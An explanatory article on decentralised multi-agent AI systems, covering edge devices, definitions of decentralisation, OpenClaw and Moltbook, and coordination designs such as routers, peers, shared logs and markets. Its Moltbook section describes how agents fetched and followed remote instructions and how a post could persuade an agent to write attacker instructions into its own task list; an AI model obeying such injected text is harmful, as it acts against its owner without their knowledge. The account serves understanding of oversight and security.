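# Decentralised multi-agent AI systems: architectures and oversight

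## Agents, edge devices and what a central server does

A decentralised multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that run on separate devices, such as phones, home gateways, robots or private computers, and work together without a central server. In most AI services, by contrast, a company runs the model in a data centre and can read the logs, change the software and switch the service off. Without the data centre, those powers move elsewhere or disappear. The system's design affects where they go, how much people can see of the system, what they can stop and who is responsible for the results.

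The idea is older than language models. In June 1980, 22 researchers met for the first workshop on distributed artificial intelligence. *Report on the Workshop on Distributed AI* (Davis, 1980) described the field as the study of problems that do not suit a single machine, such as handling data from a sensor network that produces more than one site can process. Engineers already knew how to spread data over many computers, and the workshop's participants wanted to spread control as well. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) defined "decentralized" strictly as having neither global control nor global data storage. In Smith's system, machines shared out tasks through announcements, bids and awards. This early work assumed, as Davis stated, that all the machines serve one task and are perfectly willing to help each other. Agents with different owners and makers do not meet that assumption,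 which causes much of the difficulty in overseeing them.

### The basic terms

An agent is an AI model, usually a language model, that software runs in a loop. The model plans a step, and the software uses a tool to carry it out, for example by querying a database, making a payment or sending a command to a battery. The software then returns the result to the model, which plans the next step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, uses this loop to distinguish agents from other programs. By its definition, a program that sends one prompt to a model and prints the answer is not an agent. The loop also makes agents harder to supervise than chatbots, because each step depends on the result of the last, so nobody can predict the whole course of action from the original instruction.

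A multi-agent system has two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know, for example by sending messages or editing a shared file. Two agents on separate phones that never exchange anything are not a multi-agent system. When Reid and colleagues consulted banks, insurers, online marketplaces and start-ups in mid-2026, they found few that had connected agents on purpose. The main exception was coding tools that start helper agents for parts of a job. Much of the evidence about decentralised systems therefore comes from prototypes and simulations.

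An agent has a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, and an operator, who runs it and can change or stop it. Often they are the same person, but if a daughter sets up an agent on her own computer to pay her father's bills, the father is the principal and the daughter is the operator.

An edge device is a computer at or near the place where data arises and actions happen. *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded Agent Systems at the Edge* (Rüb and Gerhards, 2026) divides these devices into gateways and microcontrollers. Gateways are small always-on computers that cost roughly $50 to $200 or more and have gigabytes of memory, enough for a small language model. Microcontrollers are the $2 to $10 chips inside sensors and valves, with less than 512 kilobytes of working memory. A model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) takes about 4 gigabytes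 even after compression to four bits per parameter, some 8,000 times what such a chip holds. A microcontroller can recognise a keyword or react when a reading crosses a threshold, but it relies on a bigger computer for anything like planning.

Gateways mostly run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. *Multi-agent LLMs on the Cloud-Edge-IoT Continuum* (Moghaddam, Santilli and colleagues, 2026) maps 45 studies of language-model systems spread over cloud, edge and sensors. Open models below 8 billion parameters dominate in the 29 studies that used physical hardware. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, though the strongest of them are far too large for a gateway. For oversight, it matters more that nobody can recall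 the weights after release, and that users can remove safeguards more easily than from a closed model, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot withdraw a copy on somebody's gateway, whereas a company that serves a model from its own data centre can withdraw it overnight.

### Ten homes on one street

The later arguments use an invented example of ten homes on a street, numbered 1 to 10. Each home has a gateway that runs one agent built on a small open-weight model. Some homes have solar panels or batteries and some only consume electricity. The agents trade electricity directly with one another in half-hour slots. Maker A supplied the gateways in homes 1 to 4, maker B those in homes 5 to 7 and maker C those in homes 8 to 10. Each household is its agent's principal and also its operator, since it can change the settings,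 install or refuse the maker's updates, and unplug the gateway. Each gateway keeps a record of its own messages and trades. The homes still have their ordinary grid connection and pay their supplier for any electricity the street cannot provide, but no utility server takes part in the trading.

The invented street has a real precedent in HOMEBOTS, which Ygge, Akkermans and colleagues (1999) described in *The HOMEBOTS System and Field Test*. They gave every electrical load, such as a water heater, its own software agent and let the agents buy and sell power for the hours ahead. They explained that such agents need to deal with each other because, if each one simply moved its consumption to the cheapest hour, all would pick the same hour and create a new peak. In a simulated case with nine water heaters and a public building, the market moved load out of the peak hour. A field test in south-east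 Sweden showed that messages over the power line travelled fast enough for the purpose. Unlike the invented street, HOMEBOTS was a service for utilities to run, and it had auctioneers, programs that collected the bids and computed the prices.

### What the server does

In a centralised system the server usually does five jobs:

1. It assigns work. An orchestrator, an agent or program that splits a task, hands out the parts and merges the results, keeps track of which agent has which part.
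2. It holds shared memory. All agents read and write one copy of the plan, the prices or the stock list, so they rarely act on different versions.
3. It lists and authenticates agents. A registry records which agents exist, how to reach them and what they can do, and the server checks that a message in an agent's name really came from that agent.
4. It keeps logs. Messages pass through one place, which records them in one order and by one clock.
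5. It changes or stops agents. Whoever runs the server can install a new version, withdraw a permission or shut everything down.

The server's jobs still need doing after it is removed. On the street, something still has to match sellers with buyers, and home 9 still needs a way to check that an offer in home 4's name is genuine. Each job moves to the agents, the households, the makers or some shared record, or nobody does it. The designs that replace the server, from local leaders to markets, differ mainly in how they divide these jobs. Jobs that nobody does are easy to overlook. Households would notice on the first day if nothing matched buyers with sellers, but they may not notice the lack of a common log until the first dispute, and a missing stop switch can go unnoticed for years.

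Engineers still have good reasons to want to remove the central server. In *Beyond Scaling*, Tian, Cai and colleagues (2026) credit a central orchestrator with clear accountability, predictable resource use and easy debugging, but they also point out that all work queues up in one place and that the whole system fails if the orchestrator does. Both the advantages and the weaknesses arise because everything passes through one point.

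### Oversight, attribution and accountability

Oversight is people's ability to see what a system does, understand it and intervene. Attribution is tracing an outcome to the agents and people whose actions caused it. Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain an outcome and bear the consequences. A central server tends to provide all three together, so they are easy to confuse.

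Suppose the agent in home 4 sells the same 3 kilowatt-hours to home 6 and home 9 one evening. Only home 6 gets them, so home 9 has to pay its supplier as well as home 4. The next morning, the two buyers compare the records on their gateways and find two sales with home 4's digital signature. They have attribution, since they know which agent made both sales. But there was no oversight, because nobody was watching when the second sale went through and nobody could have blocked it. There is no accountability either. The household in home 4 blames maker A, maker A points to its terms of use, and no contract settles who owes home 9 its money.

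The reverse can also happen. If a residents' association had promised to explain and put right every failed trade, home 9 could have turned to it even if both gateways had lost their records. Such a promise has to be arranged separately from better logging, and it would not have prevented the second sale.

### Why designers move agents to the edge

Designers usually give four reasons for running agents on local devices: delay, privacy, cost and working offline.

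Tian and colleagues, who argue that personal agents belong on people's own devices, estimate that a typical autonomous task takes 50 to 100 sequential steps and that using a cloud model adds 200 to 500 milliseconds of network delay to each step. The total delay, excluding computation, is therefore between 10 seconds (50 × 0.2) and 50 seconds (100 × 0.5) per task. An agent that has its model and tools on the same device avoids this delay.

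The sum leaves out the model's own running time, which is often longer on a small device. Rüb and Gerhards estimate 200 milliseconds to several seconds for one reasoning response on a gateway. At two seconds a step, 50 steps take 100 seconds, twice the worst network delay above. The local agent finishes sooner only if its model is less than 200 to 500 milliseconds slower per step than the one in the cloud. Tian and colleagues put current laptop and phone chips at about 30 to 80 tokens (word fragments) a second, so they produce 15 to 40 tokens, roughly a sentence, in half a second. A local model that writes out a long plan at every step can easily use up the time saved by avoiding the network. These delays matter little for the ten homes, since 50 seconds is less than 3 per cent of a half-hour slot, but they matter a great deal for a voice assistant or a robot.

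Privacy is probably the better reason for the street to run the model locally. If the model runs on the gateway, raw readings can stay in the house. If it runs in the cloud, encryption protects the content in transit, but the provider still sees usage patterns, as Rüb and Gerhards note. Tian and colleagues add that sensor streams, open files and the momentary state of a machine often go stale or are reduced to summaries before a remote model can act on them. Privacy motivates many of the local designs that Moghaddam and colleagues mapped, but only two of the 45 studies measure the privacy benefit. Trading with peers also leaks information, because when a home offers most of its evening battery charge for sale, its nine neighbours can guess that nobody is in.

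The cost argument for using a household gateway is that cloud providers charge for each call, while the household has already paid for the gateway, so an extra step costs almost nothing. This holds for agents that work all day but is weaker for occasional use, because the gateway costs many times as much as a microcontroller and a local model draws significant power. Rüb and Gerhards estimate that a device that reasons roughly once an hour uses far less energy if it sends the question to the cloud.

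Working offline is the simplest of the four. An agent with its own model keeps working when the internet connection fails, while a device that depends on the cloud falls back on basic safety rules. The street could keep trading through an outage, as long as the gateways can reach each other over a local link.

The rival proposal is a hybrid, in which routine steps run on the device and difficult reasoning goes to the cloud. Tian and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against their position. They accept the hybrid for deep research and unfamiliar programming, but maintain that most of what people ask of a personal agent is scheduling, calling other services and summarising structured material, which small models already handle. They cite WideSeek-R1-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters that performs comparably to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on benchmarks of tool use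 and information seeking. DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025, so the result doesn't show how small models compare with current cloud models. Tian and colleagues also acknowledge that benchmarks may miss errors that build up over long use.

It also acknowledges that most agent requests in 2026 still go to the cloud, for both commercial and technical reasons. Model providers earn money per token, and only a few companies control the operating systems on which a built-in agent would run. Small models are also much less able than large ones to recover from their mistakes, and the software that would catch their errors is not yet reliable enough for everyday use.

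Rüb and Gerhards favour a tiered design, with simple sensors at the bottom, gateways that reason locally above them and the cloud for the rest. They think a full agent on every device is neither feasible nor necessary. Their analysis is conceptual and has no measurements, but for a mixed workload the hybrid design looks stronger, because even its critics send the hard cases to the cloud. The pure edge design makes most sense where data must stay in the building or the connection often fails.

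A hybrid also keeps a server involved for some requests, so somebody can log them, refuse them or withdraw service. Rüb and Gerhards propose a governance layer that records actions and enforces policy on every device, including gateways that do their own reasoning. Delay, cost and offline use are reasons to run the model at the edge, but they give little reason to drop such a layer, because a gateway that runs its own model can still report to a server whenever it has a connection. Privacy is a partial exception, because a complete log of a household's trades is itself sensitive.

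## What can be decentralised: place, control, ownership and authority

A system can be decentralised in where its agents run, how they reach decisions, who owns its parts or who sets its rules. People often use the word for one of these without saying whether the others apply. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), for instance, describes the agents on Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents, as a "decentralized population", although they all posted to one website run by a single team.

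### Four questions

Four questions keep these meanings apart:

1. Place: on which machines do the agents and their models run?
2. Control: which component decides an agent's next step, an orchestrator or the agent itself?
3. Ownership: who owns the devices, the models and the services that the agents depend on?
4. Authority: who can set or change the rules, for example by installing new software, admitting members or rewriting the agents' instructions?

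On the street of ten homes, place, control and ownership are all split ten ways. Authority is harder to assign, because a household that lets maker A install updates automatically has handed over much of its authority while still owning the gateway. Authority also differs from control. The agent in home 4 decides whether to accept a particular offer, but whoever writes its software decides how it compares offers.

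The answers to questions about place, control, ownership and authority can differ for each part of a system, because an agent's software, its model and the services it uses may all have different owners. Finer divisions exist, such as Hu and Rong's six layers, but these four questions are usually enough to find centralisation that nobody has mentioned.

### Baran's networks and Buterin's three axes

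Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, wanted a network whose stations could still communicate after an enemy attack. In *On Distributed Communications* (1964), he compared three layouts. In a centralised network, every station connects to one hub. A decentralised network has several interconnected hubs, each with its own cluster of stations. In a distributed network, stations connect to their neighbours in a mesh, without hubs.

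Baran scored a layout by the share of stations that survived an attack and could still reach the largest group of survivors. In a simulated mesh of 324 stations, about three times the minimum number of links was enough to withstand very heavy attacks, with almost no stations lost beyond those destroyed. But losing a few hubs could stop communication across a decentralised network. Baran therefore used "decentralised" for a halfway stage and "distributed" for the robust design.

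This distinction describes how many machines and links a group of agents can lose before it splits into disconnected parts. It also covers one kind of control, the choice of routes, which Baran's stations made from their own records of recent traffic without a central control point. It does not cover ownership or authority. The US Air Force sponsored the work, and a single military command could own every station in a fully distributed network and set all its rules.

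Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, added the question of who is in charge. (A blockchain is a shared record that many computers copy and extend under common rules.) In a 2017 essay, which the Foundation for Economic Education republished as *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*, he complained that popular explanations used near-identical diagrams with the words "decentralized" and "distributed" swapped. He proposed three separate axes:

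- Architectural: how many physical computers make up the system, and how many can fail at once without stopping it?
- Political: how many people or organisations ultimately control those computers?
- Logical: do the system's interface and data behave like one object or like a loose swarm?

Buterin tests the logical axis by asking whether both halves of a system would keep working if it were cut in two, users included. The street passes if homes 1 to 5 and homes 6 to 10 can each go on trading among themselves. If all ten rely on one shared record of who owes what, the street fails, because the two halves would soon hold different versions. A blockchain fails for the same reason. Buterin describes it as architecturally and politically decentralised but logically centralised, and he considered logical centralisation often useful.

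For agents, the political axis needs to be split. It counts the people or organisations that control the computers, but a computer's owner may have no control over the model that plans the agent's steps or the website that supplies its instructions. The axes also don't show which component makes the decisions. A company's thousand machines could all take instructions from one orchestrator or each select their own actions, and the system's position on the political axis would be the same.

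The venture capital firm a16z replied, in *The Four Horsemen of Centralization*, that only the political sense of "decentralised" is useful, because engineers already have words such as "redundant" and "fault tolerant" for the others. Power matters most for accountability, but place still matters for oversight. A regulator with the legal right to stop ten gateways in ten different houses would still have to reach each house.

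### Distributed, federated, open and edge

"Distributed" usually means only that a system runs on several connected machines, so a single company's data centre qualifies. That data centre fails Smith's stricter test for "decentralized" if one program controls every machine. "Edge" also describes place, and a company can own every edge device and direct them all from its head office.

"Federated" describes several organisations that each run their own centre and follow common rules so that their users can deal with each other, as email providers do. The word has a different meaning in machine learning, where federated learning trains a model on data that stay on many devices, usually with a central server that combines the results. Tian and colleagues discuss it under the heading of decentralised learning, although usually the data are decentralised and control of the training is not.

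"Open" describes what people are permitted to do with code or model weights. Anyone may run an open-weight model at home, but a company may also run it in a data centre under its own rules. Openness does let users take a copy and leave. Buterin made a similar point about online communities that use a central forum for convenience. The forum's owners run the only server, but they have little political power when all members agree to move elsewhere if the owners misbehave.

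### Three hard cases

In trend's *Chancen der KI*, an interview from autumn 2026, the developer Peter Steinberger, who works at OpenAI, estimated that about 50 agents were working for him at that moment, about 20 of them converting one piece of software. At work, each of his agents has to justify certain actions, such as sending a file, to a guardian agent. If a swarm like this ran in one data centre without an orchestrator, and the agents divided the work by bargaining, control would be decentralised. Ownership and authority would stay with one operator, who could impose guardians on all 50 agents or shut them down. Large swarms are most likely to run in data centres because, as Tian and colleagues point out, a data centre spreads the cost of extra agents, while each extra agent on an edge device uses up its battery, memory and cooling capacity.

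A fleet of 200 warehouse robots with one owner is decentralised in both place and control if each robot chooses its own route and gives way to its neighbours. An injured worker knows which company to sue, and the company can replace the software on every robot. But the company may not be able to foresee a traffic jam that 200 separate decisions produce, so decentralised control can make a system hard to predict even when responsibility is clear. Buterin's closest example is a content delivery network, in which one company controls many machines around the world that store copies of web pages.

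Buzz, a workspace for people and agents from the payments company Block, keeps its membership list and workspace history on a server called a relay, but members' agents can run open models on spare computing power that other members choose to lend. Iroh's *Buzz*, a September 2026 account by the supplier of the networking software, describes how the machines connect. The lender's machine publishes a signed note of its current address. Another member's software finds the note through the relay, checks the address and connects directly to the lender's machine, so requests to the model never pass through the relay.

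Buzz is therefore decentralised in where models run and who owns the computers, but whoever manages the membership has authority over admission. The relay's operator can see who belongs and shut a member out, but cannot read a request to a model by watching the relay. The lender's machine has to process that request, so a member who borrows computing power trusts a colleague instead of a cloud company. If an agent used a borrowed model to plan something harmful, the relay's workspace history might include the surrounding conversation but would not include the exchange with the model.

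### OpenClaw and its models

Steinberger is best known for OpenClaw, an open-source program he released in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It runs in the background on a user's computer and connects a language model to files, email, calendars and messaging apps. In July 2026 a non-profit foundation took over the project and promised, in OpenClaw's announcement, an agent that "answers to you and you alone". Steinberger still makes the main technical decisions, but the licence lets anyone alter a copy.

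Many of these local agents called a model in a company's data centre, so they depended on that company's terms. On 4 April 2026 Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their flat-rate Claude plans with OpenClaw. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026), a busy agent could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of computing in a day at Anthropic's developer prices. At those rates, a $200 monthly plan would cover between one and five hours. Some users reported that their costs rose 10 to 50 times.

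Anthropic changed what it cost to run thousands of agents with one decision, although it owned none of the users' computers. Its power was limited because users could pay by consumption or switch to another company's model. The change would not have affected a user whose agent ran an open-weight model at home.

### Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 and became a second centre for OpenClaw agents. Its co-founder Matt Schlicht had an AI write all the code. Agents could post, comment and vote, while people could officially only watch. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that over 150,000 agents registered within three days.

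To join Moltbook, a user sent their agent a link to an instruction file. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat", a timer that activates the agent at intervals to work through a list of tasks. Moltbook's file included an instruction to add a task to that list, which was to fetch a second file from Moltbook's server every few hours and follow whatever instructions it contained. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, warned on 30 January that users had to hope the site's owner would never turn against them and nobody would break into it.

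The next day, the security firm Wiz found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's database. The website's public code contained a database key, which would have been harmless if Moltbook had set rules for who could read or change each record, but it hadn't. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database exposed access tokens for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained passwords for other services. Anyone with a token could post as that agent, but the token didn't give access to the owner's computer. Wiz was also able to edit a live post. Moltbook's team fixed the last vulnerability just over three hours after Wiz first contacted them.

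Write access mattered because agents read the posts. Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* explains that an attacker could have gone further by writing a post that persuaded an agent to copy an instruction into its own task list, which the agent could edit. The instruction would then appear to come from the owner at every later heartbeat. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the result as a way for a few people to influence many agents, often without the knowledge of the people who set them up.

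| Part | Where it ran | Who owned or ran it | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software and task list | Users' computers | Users | Users, and the agent itself |
| Language model | Often a company's data centre | The model's provider | The provider |
| Accounts and posts | One hosted database | Moltbook | Moltbook, and anyone online until 1 February |
| Recurring instructions | Moltbook's server | Moltbook | Moltbook |

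Only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million accounts, an average of 88 each, and a simple script could register more. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) draws on posts collected over 40 days from about 121,000 accounts, about 8 per cent of the total.

It is also unclear how often the agents were in control. Li reasoned that an agent running on its heartbeat schedule posts at regular intervals, and that human prompting makes the intervals irregular. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15 per cent were regular enough to count as autonomous and 55 per cent irregular enough to suggest human prompting. These percentages are best read as rough estimates, because timing is an indirect sign and Li found no link between it and signs of human influence in the posts' content.

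There is stronger evidence that Moltbook itself could steer the agents, even though they ran on thousands of computers it did not own. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the site and found six changes to its instructions. Agents ignored advice to upvote good posts until Moltbook made it a step in the recurring checklist. After Moltbook redesigned the checklist on 1 March, the number of posts per day halved. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other events may have contributed, but the changes in behaviour came quickly and followed the text the agents were executing.

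Authority of this kind can also pass to a new owner without changing anything on users' computers. In March 2026 Meta agreed to buy Moltbook. The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions* quotes a Meta executive who saw value in the site's registry, which ties agents to their human owners.

### Hidden centres

Because Moltbook kept every account in one database, a flaw there put them all at risk, but one team could also protect them all. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset all the tokens so that stolen ones stopped working. If the flaw had been in software on users' own machines, about 17,000 owners would have had to install a fix. Li also found that four accounts had produced 32 per cent of all comments, and that their share fell to 0.5 per cent after Moltbook intervened. Outside researchers benefited too, because they could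 collect more than a million posts from one public source, which would not have been possible with private messages between home computers.

Whoever runs a centre can control only what passes through it. When Moltbook went offline, the posts stopped, but the agents stayed on their owners' computers with the same access to files and email. The operator also has to use that control. Moltbook had set no effective limit on how fast accounts could register, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found leaked passwords and discussions of attack methods that nobody had removed. A centre that nobody acknowledges is a particular risk because it can fail like any other, but no one is responsible for monitoring it.

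IT-Administrator's *OpenClaw Enterprise* reports that the OpenClaw Foundation has since begun to build a version for companies that adds central management and audit functions, because many IT departments ban such agents. Each company can run this version on its own systems and oversee its own agents, so the agents don't all depend on the same overseer.

The makers' update servers are also hidden centres on the street. Buterin warned that separate machines offer little protection if they share a fault, like four jet engines from one factory. If each gateway independently breaks down on one day in 100, all four of maker A's gateways will break down together on one day in 100 million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). But if maker A sends out a faulty update on one day in 1,000 and all four install it automatically, they will fail together 100,000 times as often. The same server could also deliver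 a fix for home 4's double selling to all four homes overnight. A household that has turned off automatic updates avoids the faulty update but has to install the fix itself.

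## How agents divide work without a central server

An agent that cannot finish a task alone has to find another agent, hand over part of the work, keep track of it and recognise when it is done. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, list what any group of agents has to settle: who may send messages to whom, who decides, when agents wait for each other, how to combine their results, when to stop and what to do after a failure. A central orchestrator settles all of this itself. Without one, agents can follow local leaders, deal directly with each other as peers, share a workspace, trade in a market or follow simple rules for reacting to their neighbours. Most real systems mix these designs, and several that their makers call decentralised still have a central component.

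### Local leaders

In a local-leader design, small groups of agents each follow a nearby coordinator, and no coordinator governs the whole. The nearest example is a system that Guan, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Symphony-Coord*. A user's task goes to several planning agents, which split it into subtasks. For each subtask, a small program called a router scores the available agents on their declared skills, past success and recent reliability, and keeps the best few. It then picks the agent with the highest value of

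expected reward + β × uncertainty

The router calculates the expected reward from the skill match and the agent's current load, delay, reputation and availability, weighting each factor by how well it has predicted success so far. The uncertainty term is large when the router has little experience with agents in that condition, so the router sometimes tries an unproven agent. β sets how readily it does this. Several chains of agents work through the task in parallel, and a vote decides the final answer. The router then updates its weights.

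On 100 medical questions, this system answered 86 per cent correctly, compared with 52 per cent when it picked agents at random. A version that split tasks and shortlisted agents but never learned from results reached 77 per cent, so learning added 9 percentage points. Part of the reward goes to agents that agree with the majority. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this can reinforce a mistake most agents share.

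If a worker stops responding, the router chooses another. Losing the router is worse, because only the router chooses the next agent and keeps the record of the task. The router can see all of each task it handles, while a worker can see only its own subtask. The design is therefore decentralised only if different groups have different routers. A single router that serves every task is an orchestrator, and the paper's appendix calls it one.

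A leader's ability matters too. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) gives the example of a group that elects a weak agent as leader and then accepts its answer by majority vote, although other agents have better answers.

### Peers

In a peer-to-peer design, agents exchange messages and tasks directly, and each decides for itself where to send them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *Symphony*, a forerunner of Symphony-Coord from the same company, in this way:

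1. A user's question goes to several planning agents, and each splits it into subtasks in its own way.
2. For each subtask, the planner broadcasts a short description to all agents.
3. Each agent compares the description with its own skills and returns a score between 0 and 1.
4. The agent with the highest score receives the subtask along with the earlier results, does the work and passes everything on.
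5. When all the chains of subtasks have finished, a weighted vote picks the answer.

Agents pass a job's state along with the job, so no agent sees all the chains of agents while they run, but a shared ledger lists every agent's skills and availability. Agents score their own skills, and a chain's weight in the final vote is the average of its agents' scores. An agent that overstates its skills therefore gets both more work and more influence.

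With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, Symphony raised accuracy on 138 reasoning questions from 73 to 86 per cent. When Wang and colleagues assigned subtasks at random, accuracy was still 83 per cent, a difference of five questions, so finding the right agent contributed little. Most of the gain probably came from splitting the problem and voting. On competition mathematics, another small model, Mistral-7B, scored 6 per cent alone and 4 per cent in Symphony.

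The robustness tests removed the voting or the matching, but none removed a device. If an agent disappears halfway through a subtask, its chain produces no answer, and the vote would stall because, as described, it waits for every chain.

*AgentNet* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives each agent more discretion. An agent that receives a task can do all of it, forward it unchanged, or do the part that suits it and send the rest on. After each task, the software strengthens links between agents that worked well together and cuts weak ones. The task ends when an agent completes it or when all its parts are done. It also ends if it returns to an agent that has already had it, which prevents endless loops but can leave the work unfinished.

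In one published example, three agents forwarded a multiple-choice question about the order of adjectives, a fourth worked out the rule and a fifth confirmed the answer. Each hop requires at least one model run, so letting agents forward tasks freely can cause long delays on slow devices.

Yang and colleagues call AgentNet fully decentralised, but it compares each task with the skills of every agent, both to choose the first agent and to forward the task. Some component therefore has to keep an up-to-date list of every agent's skills, even though no component tracks every task. With the model DeepSeek-V3, AgentNet answered 94 of 100 reasoning questions correctly, compared with 92 for the best single-agent method. Its advantage over other multi-agent systems was larger with the weaker Qwen-turbo, where it scored 92 against 75.

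Peers can also send messages without choosing who receives them. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a publish-subscribe system in which each agent declares what kind of message it can handle. A default agent, such as an analyst, receives the question first and publishes its result. Each agent has its own matching program, called a broker, which passes the agent's result to others with suitable declarations, and these publish in turn. The exchange stops when the active agents signal that they have finished or when it reaches a step limit, and one agent then writes the answer. A new agent joins by declaring what it can handle, and nobody has to redraw the network when an agent leaves. However, each broker searches the declarations of all the other agents, so every device needs a current copy of them.

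### Keeping the delegator responsible

When a task passes through several peers, it may be unclear which agent should notice if something goes wrong. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) address this by making an agent that delegates work responsible for monitoring, verifying and repairing it.

Suppose agent A needs help from agent B. A proposes an outcome and terms, including permissions, a budget, a deadline and a test of completion. B has no duty until it accepts. It then does the work, reports important changes and submits evidence. A checks the evidence against the agreed test before marking the commitment as discharged. If B fails or breaks the terms, A closes the commitment and can recruit another agent. Software rules block actions that don't fit the current stage, such as starting work before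 B has agreed.

When agent A gives agent B a job, B can delegate part of it to agent C. B is then responsible for supervising C and still has to deliver the result to A. This mechanism combines the local-leader and peer-to-peer designs, because any agent that delegates work becomes the local leader for that work.

Each agent sees only the commitments it is party to, so no agent sees the whole arrangement. This causes problems when an agent in the middle of a chain fails. Suppose A delegates work to B, and B delegates some of it to C. If B's device loses power, A notices the missed deadline and can find a replacement. But A may have no record of C, so the replacement may order the same work again when C has already finished it and has no agent to report to.

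The tests used teams of 16 agents and divided the tools among them at random, so no agent could finish a task alone. Claw-Eval contains 300 office and service tasks with deliberate failures, and Claw-Eval-Live contains 105 tasks based on current business workflows. The table gives scores out of 100. "Best rival" is the highest score among ten other coordination methods, including AgentNet.

| Test and model | New mechanism | Best rival | AgentNet |
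|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval, Qwen3-4B | 63.0 | 44.3 | 36.4 |
| Claw-Eval, GPT-5.4 | 72.8 | 66.5 | 49.1 |
| Claw-Eval-Live, Qwen3-4B | 61.4 | 59.5 | 48.5 |
| Claw-Eval-Live, GPT-5.4 | 79.4 | 71.9 | 50.0 |

The improvement was largest for the small model on Claw-Eval, which is encouraging for edge devices because a 4-billion-parameter model fits on a gateway. With GPT-5.4, the mechanism made less difference on tasks that need no cooperation, tying for first in competition mathematics and scoring 1.5 points below the best alternative in programming.

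Nguyen and colleagues also recorded what happened after a tool or service failed on Claw-Eval. With GPT-5.4, an agent reported the failure in every case and changed its approach in 99 per cent of cases, and 67 per cent of those changes worked. Multiplying the last two figures suggests that the team overcame about 66 per cent of failures. The same calculation gives about 46 per cent for the best rival, AutoGen. Most rivals also detected failures but fixed a smaller share of them. The comparison is approximate because each method faced different failures.

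Removing the delegator's duties cut the Claw-Eval score from 72.8 to 60.4, and removing those of the agent doing the work cut it to 50.4. The full system gives the task to all 16 agents at once, and the score fell to 61.5 when only the most suitable agent received it. Something outside the team therefore still starts the work, and each agent has a directory of all the others.

In a separate test, the monitoring part of the mechanism was given records of failed jobs and had to identify the agent at fault and its decisive error. Scores run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed and false accusations. With GPT-5.4, it scored 66 for the agent, 24 for the error and 15 for getting both right together. The average of 35 was well above the 25 of the best model in the comparison, but a supervising agent that can usually identify which agent failed may still be unable to identify what to repair. In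 another test, on recognising harmful behaviour, the small model scored 74, compared with 71 for the best specialised safety model.

### Shared workspaces

In a shared-workspace design, agents coordinate by reading and writing a common record. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov trace the idea to Linda, a 1985 programming model in which programs left data in a shared space for others to pick up, without having to specify which ones.

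*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes DeLM, in which coding agents share a workspace made up of a task list and a log that they can only add to. The first agent reserves part of the job and lists the rest for its peers. Any agent can then claim an open task or add a new one. The first agent to claim a task gets it, and each agent may hold only one unfinished claim. Agents post results as soon as others can use them, and they correct a mistake by adding a new entry.

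In one test, two of the four agents designing an optical device had started to adjust the same five measurements. One saw the other's claim in the log, stopped its own search and went back to a different part of the design. When Mao and colleagues hid which agent was doing what, two agents were slower than one.

In DeLM, each agent assembles its own complete solution and submits it when its evidence covers every requirement, so the system never has to decide that the group has finished. Duplicate solutions are harmless in software, because a second program can go unused, but the method is unsuitable for actions that must happen only once, such as selling the energy stored in a battery.

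Software around the agents tracks which of them are still running. If an agent stops before finishing its task, another can rebuild the missing part from whatever the first agent had posted. Any unposted work is lost.

The tests used ten long tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work. Two DeLM agents with Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 93 per cent of runs and took 65 minutes on average, while a single Claude Code agent with the same model succeeded in 82 per cent and took 131 minutes. Four agents took 53 minutes but succeeded in 89 per cent, partly because a flaw in one shared component could spread into several solutions. The researchers chose long tasks, where sharing should help most, so the gain on short jobs is probably smaller.

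Every agent can read the whole record and see all the posted work, as could an overseer with access to it. The record was short, averaging under 15,000 tokens by the end of a task. But DeLM keeps a single task list, and a group of home gateways would need a copy on each device. Two agents could then claim the same task before their copies matched, so the devices would have to agree on which claim came first to apply the rule that the first claim wins.

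### Markets

In a market design, agents allocate work or goods through offers, bids and contracts. In Smith's Contract Net, which set the pattern, a machine with a task (the buyer) announces it, along with the conditions for bidding and a deadline. Other machines bid, and the buyer awards the contract to one of them. The contractor can announce parts of the job to subcontractors, and it reports back when it has finished. If it fails, the buyer can announce the task again. Any machine can be a buyer in one contract and a contractor in another.

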